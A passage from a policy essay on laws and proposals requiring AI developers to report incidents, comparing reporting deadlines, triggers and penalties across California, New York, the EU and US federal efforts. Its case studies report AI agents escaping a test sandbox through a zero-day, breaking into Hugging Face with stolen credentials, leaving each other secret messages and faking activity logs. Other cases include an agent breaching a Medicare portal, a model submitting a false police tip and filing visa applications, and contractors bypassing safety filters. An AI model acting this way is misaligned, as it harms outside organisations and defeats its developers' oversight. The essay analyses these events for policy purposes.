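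It is less clear that the withdrawal protected anyone. The Decoder reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit code. These findings come from the investigation by Anthropic and the government, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. If they are right, the withdrawal hindered attackers very little but left customers without the model until about 1 July, when *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported its return.

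The lack of a patch matters less for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. The developer can change a filter for every user at once, without waiting for customers to install anything, and secrecy can end once the filter is in place. An AI rule could count the deadline for the final report from that point, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act allows for measures other than a patch, provided the rule also required the developer to state how often the attack still succeeds.

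For open-weight models the argument holds almost completely, because an attacker who runs his own copy faces no filters or account bans, and the developer can't withdraw the model from him. Reports on closed models may still help defenders prepare for open-weight ones. *Policy Pulse* cites a CAISI evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, about eight months behind the best closed models at hacking. If that gap is typical, a report on what a closed model can do today gives the owners of likely targets some months to prepare before anyone can download a comparable model.

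## What AI developers must report now, and what has been proposed

Three laws require, or soon will require, developers of the most capable AI models to report incidents to a public authority. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act covers the largest models sold there. All three resemble the EU's rule for exploited software vulnerabilities more than China's rule for all known ones, because they require a report only after an event, usually one that caused harm. A developer that learns of a jailbreak or a dangerous capability does not have to file an incident report under any of them until an incident occurs.

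### California and New York

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to frontier developers. The text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines them as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

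- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

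A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

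These definitions leave out a lot. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best model in the world and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell California. The legislature could have used the wider definition in the same act's whistleblower chapter, which also counts stolen weights that lead to property damage when defining which employees it protects.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law requires Cal OES's reporting form to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The reports are exempt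 from California's public records law, but Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, and only large frontier developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for those that don't.

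The amending bill published by the New York State Senate defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California's law. The law firm Wiley confirms in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the thresholds for computing power and revenue are also the same. New York's reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. It runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act leaves open how much checking a router maker may do before it counts as aware of an attack. New York's wording mostly settles that question for AI developers, because a developer with convincing logs cannot spend another week making sure before the 72 hours start.

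The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may share them with other government bodies at its discretion. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, reports that Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

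Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Article 55 duty is separate from the one in Article 73, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents deals only with Article 73, so developers of large models have less official guidance.

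Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of victims and no billion-dollar minimum for damage, so one person's death is enough.

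The Act sets no deadline in days for large models, but the Code of Practice does. The Code is voluntary, and developers including OpenAI have signed it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Its deadlines depend on the harm, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A developer has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harms, such as harm to health short of death. For a death or a disruption of infrastructure, reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough to require a report. A developer that lacks some of the information must still file on time and record what is missing.

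The five-day category includes cyberattacks, which are not among the four outcomes in Article 3 of the Act. A developer that has signed the Code has therefore promised to report some events that the Act may not require it to report.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident: injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer outside a test for it | The same | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
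| Clock | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; under the Code 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; may go to other state bodies and the federal government | Exempt from public records law; may go to other government bodies | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
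| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Article 101 of the AI Act caps EU fines for developers of large models at the same amount that Latham & Watkins gives as the maximum for failing to report incidents with high-risk systems. The Commission has been able to enforce the reporting duty for large models only since 2 August 2026.

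### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real incident tested this wording in July 2026. Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

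OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages from public repositories. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account of what happened next. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service, gained wider privileges, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in, using stolen credentials among other means. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. Outside investigators found that some 1,200 agents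 had discovered a shared message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The event also involved an ordinary zero-day in the package service, the kind of software vulnerability that the first laws in this history were written for. The EU's duty to report exploited software flaws had not yet begun in July. Even today it would not clearly apply, because it requires a malicious actor, and an AI agent under test in OpenAI's own network is not obviously one.

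At a state legislative committee hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The main reason is the act's harm requirement. Nobody has reported an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, although the agents did two of the things on the act's list of catastrophic conduct when they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

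That leaves deception of the developer, which requires no injury. The law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED therefore describes the exclusion too broadly when it explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. According to Mission Local, the investigation by METR, an AI research nonprofit, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like subverting the developer's monitoring.

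The case probably depends on whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that SB 53 does not explain. I would not call Snow's answer wrong, but he gave it more than two weeks before METR published. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not address the logs. New York would face the same question because its definition is the same, and its 72-hour clock would start only if the answer were yes.

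Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53 at all. This is hard to check with a reporting threshold this high, because a lack of reports to Cal OES could mean either that nothing reportable has happened or that developers aren't reporting incidents.

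On 23 July a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had notified the EU, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. OpenAI's technical report gives 20 July as the date it discovered that its agents were probably responsible, so the notification came within the Code's five-day limit. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies during tests, had both informed them before the incidents became public.

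Two differences in wording explain why OpenAI notified the European Commission but not California. The EU's AI Act does not limit reporting to catastrophic incidents, and its Code of Practice names cyberattacks. The filing does not prove that OpenAI was required to report, since it filed before the Commission could fine anyone and might have done so out of caution.

### Why a similar incident may escape the EU rule

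In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, published in the US law and national security publication Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's text gives several reasons for that concern.

The clearest gap is an exemption for research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that lawmakers and legal experts began to debate the exemption after the July attack. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a test that was meant to be contained.

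The point may not have mattered in July, because OpenAI described only one of the two models as pre-release, so the Act probably already applied to the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if every agent in a future incident ran on a model that no customer had used, the developer could argue that the whole event was testing and so outside the Act. The Commission could answer that breaking into another company isn't testing, even if it began during a test. I find the Commission's answer more convincing, but the developer's argument is not frivolous, and it would be better to settle the question before a developer faces a five-day deadline.

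The Act is also not entirely clear on how grave an event must be to count as a serious incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Yet OpenAI did file a report on a case that looks milder than the Hugging Face incident. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) describes how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for developers as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. Independent researchers counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Regnier would not give the date of the report, so whether it met any deadline is unknown.

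A regulator may soon have to take a position. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over attacks by their agents, and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

### What developers file before anything goes wrong

A few duties cover risks before they cause harm, though none sets a deadline that starts when someone finds a flaw. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. Internal use matters because the agents in the July attack were running inside OpenAI, partly on a model that no customer had. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. New York imposes the same duty, but the office there must agree to any other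 schedule.

Both states also require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. These summaries can reveal a dangerous capability well before anyone misuses it. However, the developer chooses the tests and writes the summary, and can describe a worrying result in very general terms.

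In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or once the developer knows that it will. This notification covers the model's size but not what it can do, so it indicates capability only indirectly. Developers that have signed the Code also give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release. When they report a serious incident, they must include any patterns they have detected that may be connected to it, such as data on near misses. The Code does not otherwise require them to report near misses.

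None of this is the kind of flaw report that China's software rule requires. When Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, nobody reported any resulting harm, so no incident duty in the table would have applied.

### The White House demand of October 2026

Federal law in the United States requires even less. A September 2026 explainer carried by CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, found no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Other laws cover some cases. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leak. OpenAI was not listed in July. Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October, may soon fall under the investor rule, but that rule covers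 only incidents that are material to investors, and a model escape that does little damage may not be.

In early October the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had filed visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic reported the incident to the department on 8 October. The next day the Force said that AI companies must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models, and that this was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) summarizes the statement, which Axios had obtained, and notes that it specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare effort by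 this administration to exert more power over AI developers.

"Mandates" is a strong word for the Force's demand. No statute made it a duty that a court could enforce, "immediately" did not specify how many hours developers had, and the Force had no process yet for receiving the reports. A company that ignored the demand would still be taking a real commercial risk, because in June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. But that risk would depend on how officials felt at the time, so it is a poor substitute for a rule specifying what a company must file and when.

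The process came up at the Force's first formal meeting, on 15 October. In its account of the meeting, carried by NDTV, the White House promised "protocols and mechanisms" for laboratories to give the government early warnings and regular notifications of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering and a vice chair of the Force, is designing the system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at that meeting, starting a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

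This plan is the broadest in the United States because it includes jailbreaks. California, New York and the EU require reports only after an event, whereas under this plan a jailbreak can be reportable as soon as a researcher finds it, even if nobody has misused it. The White House account does not specify which jailbreaks count. If all of them do, Michael's office will receive far more reports than it can read.

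The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents. It gives developers a definition, but it is voluntary, so it did not turn the demand into a rule.

The tone had changed by the Force's meeting on 12 November. CNA reported that day that Michael spoke of progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, which means the standards did not yet exist. Two accounts of the meeting differ on whose reports officials wanted to encourage. In CNA's account, officials discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News (2026), an Egyptian newspaper that relays Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage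 AI companies to report. According to Bloomberg's unnamed source, officials at the meeting thought the agencies' existing standards for acting against companies might be out of date and might deter companies from sharing information. If Bloomberg is right, the Force went from making an unspecified threat to proposing leniency in five weeks.

The threat remains. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that it will be the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. A developer that reports an incident to Michael's system will want to know whether prosecutors will see the report, and neither body has promised that they won't. In late November the federal government was still demanding reports but had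 not specified a form, a deadline in hours or a penalty.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could turn the demand into law, and the bills before it differ mainly in how early they would require a report. The broadest is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June 2026. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models the act covers and set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts. The department would have to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

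Capabilities are the new element, and it is harder to set a reporting deadline for them than for breaches. Hugging Face could name the day its intrusion began. But a developer testing how much a model helps with biological weapons may get one score the first week, a higher score the next week after its testers try harder, and a third after it gives the model better tools. It is unclear which score should start the seven-day deadline. The bill leaves that to the Commerce Department's thresholds, which developers will help write.

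The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, also covers only events but drops most of the harm requirements in California's law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, finds four triggers in the bill, three of which don't require harm: unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer outside a test for deception, and loss of control of a model. A developer would have 72 hours to report. On that reading, the July attack would have been reportable without any argument about faked logs, and so would any escape from a sandbox, even a harmless one that lasted a minute. The commentary, whose author says they have no legal training, argues that no networked environment is completely secure. If so, developers would often file such reports. If someone reads them, frequent reports of small escapes might give a regulator what it needs to see a pattern.

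Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial modifications, whether or not an incident had occurred or a flaw had been discovered. Developers would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after implementing the NSA's recommendations, but could also deploy it if the government missed the deadline.

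The bill's mandatory review would go well beyond current policy. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers volunteer access to their models for up to 30 days and states that it creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. The review would give the government information that no incident report contains, because its own testers could try the model instead of relying on the developer's summary. Whether it would have caught the July attack depends on what the bill means by deployment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a review that begins when a company prepares to release a model would have come too late.

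## How much fast notification is worth

The reporting deadlines in these laws and bills range from 24 hours to 15 days. Each one starts when the developer learns of the problem, so a short deadline can't make up for time lost before then. How much it helps after that depends on what the agency and the people at risk can do with the information.

### The four intervals

The time between an event and its repair has four consecutive parts. The detection interval ends when the developer learns of the event, and the notice interval ends when the developer tells the government. The warning interval ends when the people at risk hear about the problem, and the repair interval ends when a fix is in place.

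In the story of Tarn's router, criminals entered the hospital on Day 30, Tarn learned of it on Day 33, and the patch came out on Day 41. The EU's 24-hour deadline for an early warning covers one of the eleven days between the break-in and the patch, from Day 33 to Day 34.

A reporting deadline directly shortens only the time a developer takes to notify the government. The later steps happen sooner only if the agency acts when the report arrives. A developer may also stop a misbehaving agent on the day it notices the problem and write to the authorities a week later. A faster report then protects nobody from that agent, though it may still help the owner of any system the agent touched.

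### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia. The break-in happened before dawn on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

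The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public page, without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, it saw non-public aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took at most 55 days to detect the break-in and at least another 29 to report it. A 24-hour deadline running from 12 August would have brought the report forward by 28 days, a 72-hour deadline by 26 and a seven-day deadline by 22. These figures would be larger if OpenAI knew before 12 August.

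The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened it about 35 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. At 5.26 pm that day they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and at 6 pm they took the portal offline. If the flaw had been reported under a 24-hour deadline and staff had handled the email just as slowly, they would have taken the portal offline around 18 August.

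Those four weeks mattered because anyone who found the hole could have used it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a stranger finding and using it was 0.5 per cent a day. Over 28 days, the chance would be 1 − 0.995²⁸, or about 13 per cent. None of these accounts mentions a second intruder, and Services Australia rated the impact of the incident as "low". An earlier report would have removed a real but modest risk.

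### The police tip and the visa applications

On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled "someone matching the description in the area" and submitted the form. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

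Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and stopped the automated tests that had produced it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. It took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it, so a reporting deadline of 24 hours after discovery would have saved eight days, a 72-hour deadline six and a seven-day deadline two.

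The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Most of that delay was in detecting, which a reporting deadline would not have shortened. Reporting eight days sooner would not have changed anything in this case either. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic's notice, and the site had already marked it as spam. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have followed a false lead all summer, and even a prompt report in late September would have come too late to spare them most of the work.

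The discovery of the 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website is harder to date. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, the White House said that in late September Anthropic had discovered the incidents it reported. The State Department heard about the applications on 8 October. None of these accounts gives the exact day of discovery. If it was 28 September, as for the police tip, the notice interval was ten days, and the three clocks would have saved nine, seven and three days. Each day earlier that the discovery happened would add one day to all three figures.

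Accounts also differ on when the model filed the forms. MeriTalk (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that it filed all 20 between May and August 2026. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the partisan outlet PJ Media, cites a State Department official who said it filed 19 of them in August 2025. If PJ Media is right, those 19 forms went unnoticed for more than a year, but the clocks would still have saved the same number of days.

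| | Medicare portal | Visa applications | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | May and August | 18 July |
| Developer knew | 12 August at the latest | Late September (28 September assumed) | 28 September |
| Agency heard | 10 September | 8 October | 7 October |
| Detection interval | Up to 55 days | 28 to 58 days for the August forms, 120 to 150 for the May form | 72 days |
| Notice interval | At least 29 days | About 10 days | 9 days |
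| Saved by a 24-hour clock | At least 28 days | About 9 days | 8 days |
| Saved by a 72-hour clock | At least 26 days | About 7 days | 6 days |
| Saved by a seven-day clock | At least 22 days | About 3 days | 2 days |

### Finding out takes longest

Other incidents show the same pattern. On 23 July Anthropic began to search the transcripts of its hacking tests and stopped all such tests. A week later it disclosed break-ins that dated back to April. The search missed another break-in, from January, which Anthropic found only in August, according to SecurityWeek. The model involved treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning, and considered that they might belong to somebody else in only 1 per cent, so a scan for signs that it knew it was doing wrong would have found very little.

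Sometimes the developer doesn't find the problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, and the route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

A law that aimed to shorten the longest interval would require developers to search their own logs. Suppose a developer had to review, within 30 days, every test that reached the internet. If the review had worked, it would have saved 42 days in the Philadelphia case, where a 24-hour reporting deadline would have saved eight. In the Medicare case, the review would have saved up to 25 days and the reporting deadline 28. The two measures complement each other, because a developer that never searches its logs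 never triggers the reporting deadline. But a review duty is harder to write and enforce than a reporting deadline, and the January case shows that a search can miss what it is meant to find.

Quick reports may also help other developers find their own incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for that attack, which suggests a connection but does not prove one. Anthropic first looked at hacking tests, then widened the search to tests with deliberate internet access and found most of the lesser cases that way. If one company's report leads another to check its logs, a reporting deadline helps the second company find its incidents sooner, provided that somebody passes the report on.

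### How quickly attackers use software flaws

The case for requiring notification within hours rather than days comes mainly from software, where attackers have become much faster. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, calculated that the average time between a flaw's patch and its exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software, found that about 29 per cent of the flaws it first recorded as exploited in 2025 had been attacked on or before the day they were published, up from about 24 per cent in 2024. A public notice comes too late for the first victims of such flaws, and an authority can warn them earlier only if someone has told it privately.

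These figures describe only the small minority of flaws that attackers used. VulnCheck counted fewer than 900 in 2025, while the public catalogue of vulnerabilities grew by more than 40,000. The figures are a good argument for the EU's rule, which requires fast reporting once an attack has occurred, but a weaker one for China's, which requires every flaw to be reported within two days. Supporters of China's approach could reply that nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use.

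An authority that has a warning can do a lot before a patch exists. In January 2024 attackers were exploiting two unpatched flaws in remote-access products made by Ivanti, a US software company. Twelve days before the first patches came out, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to apply a temporary workaround and check for intruders. When the workaround proved insufficient, it told them to disconnect the products within 48 hours. On a smaller scale, Services Australia took the Medicare portal offline three days before it formed a team to repair the code.

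### Thin reports, wrong reports and paperwork

A developer usually knows little on the first day after it discovers an incident. It may not know how far an agent got, whether the agent is still active or whether the event was real. If the law requires an immediate report, the agency may receive one that is too vague to use, or act on one that is wrong. Even Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, a week into its search, missed the January break-in.

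False alarms could be a bigger problem than gaps. OpenAI searched billions of runs. If its method wrongly flagged one run in ten million, a review of two billion runs would produce 200 false alarms. Under a 24-hour deadline that started at the first suspicion, OpenAI would have to report every flagged run or risk a penalty for each unreported one that turned out to be a real problem.

Reports also take time from the people repairing the damage. In the week after Services Australia confirmed the flaw, its head of cybersecurity briefed the minister's advisers, consulted the agency's chief lawyer about how to approach OpenAI, and answered a Saturday text asking whether the country's AI Safety Institute knew. The institute did not know, and he replied that "the initial effort has been on verification, mitigation and hunt". These demands came from politicians, not from a reporting law, and the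 messages don't show how much repair work he put off. But a small security team that must file several reports to several authorities would also have to divide its time between reporting and repair.

OpenAI used a version of the accuracy argument to explain its 29 days, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company had wanted to give agencies a detailed account at the end of its investigation, and later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The blog also notes that the email ran to five paragraphs. To protect the portal, Services Australia needed to know only which server had the hole and how the instructions got in. OpenAI probably knew both by 12 August. The assurance about patients' records may well have needed more time, and a hasty assurance that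 proved false would have been worse than none.

The usual reply to the accuracy argument is staged reporting, in which a short first notice goes out quickly and fuller reports follow, as in the EU's three-stage process for software flaws. MeriTalk reports that Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, wants a process that is both timely and comprehensive, which is hard to achieve with a single report but possible with a series.

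Staging adds paperwork by requiring three reports instead of one, and a first notice that only announces an incident helps nobody. The first notice should give the recipient something to act on, which in the Medicare case means the address of the affected page, the route in and a phone number. The rule should also let developers correct an honest mistake without penalty, or their lawyers will delete everything uncertain from the first notice, including what the agency most needs.

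Staging doesn't settle when the clock starts, which matters as much as how long the deadline is. If OpenAI's clock had started only when it finished validating, even a 24-hour deadline might not have helped. If it had started at the first flag in the review, the real case would have been lost among false alarms. New York's "reasonable belief" standard falls between the two. For control incidents, a more concrete rule could start the clock once the developer identifies an outside system that its agent probably interacted with.

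Two earlier cases suggest that developers can meet short deadlines. OpenAI notified the European Commission within about three days of linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack, although the attack was already public, so staying silent would have been pointless. Anthropic published its findings a week after starting its search. OpenAI has since set itself deadlines of six business days to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, according to news coverage that a ministerial aide cited in the Australian messages. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish the Medicare break-in by 20 or 28 August.

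### Which AI flaws need speed

Notifying a recipient one day sooner is worth the chance of harm on that day multiplied by the share of the harm that the recipient can prevent. Fast notice to the government is therefore worth most when someone other than the developer needs to act and is able to. Anthropic closed the contractors' route to its models in 90 minutes without help from the state. No reporting deadline would have made that faster, though a report might still have let an agency check whether the contractors had misused the models.

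Fast notification is worth most for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Suppose a method gets past the safeguards of five developers and the finder tells one. The other four cannot write a filter against a method they have not seen. If an agency passes the report on immediately, a 24-hour deadline lets them start six days earlier than a seven-day deadline would. That advantage disappears if the report waits in an inbox, and early reporting could do more harm than good if the report leaks.

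Ordinary software holes that an AI agent finds in other people's systems are nearly as urgent. The agent may have broken in by accident, but someone else could use the same hole deliberately, and the owner can often close it within an hour. The same goes for an agent that is still active outside its developer's control, and for stolen model weights, where the first hours offer the best chance of tracing or blocking the copy. In these cases the developer should warn the owner of the affected system at the same time as it notifies the government, so that the owner does not have to wait for an official to pass on the warning.

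Fast notification helps little once the activity has stopped and nobody remains exposed, as with the police tip and the visa forms. A monthly summary of such cases would be almost as useful, because they mainly help reveal patterns, such as models submitting live forms when a practice copy fails. Speed also matters little for narrow jailbreaks that only one developer can fix. The Super Intelligence Force has still said it will not tolerate delayed reports, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, and its statement did not separate urgent cases from the rest.

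Dangerous capabilities need early notice too. The owners of likely targets need months to prepare for a model that hacks much better than its predecessors, so it hardly matters whether the first report comes after one day or seven. A careful measurement also helps them more than a quick one. Outsiders can start using the capability once the model is released, so a deadline of, say, 60 days before release would protect the owners better than one set in hours after discovery, though a release deadline would not cover a model that escapes during testing.

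## Whether reports are diverted to state use

A short deadline puts a report into official hands while the flaw is still open. Officials can use that time to protect people, or they can use the flaw themselves. Diversion is the use of a report for any purpose other than fixing the flaw or protecting those at risk, and the purpose that worries critics most is espionage. A reporting law arms a state's hackers only if four things are true:

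- The state receives enough detail to use the flaw before a fix exists.
- The agency that receives the report gives it to people who hack for the state.
- Those people can use the flaw in the time they have.
- They would not have had the flaw anyway.

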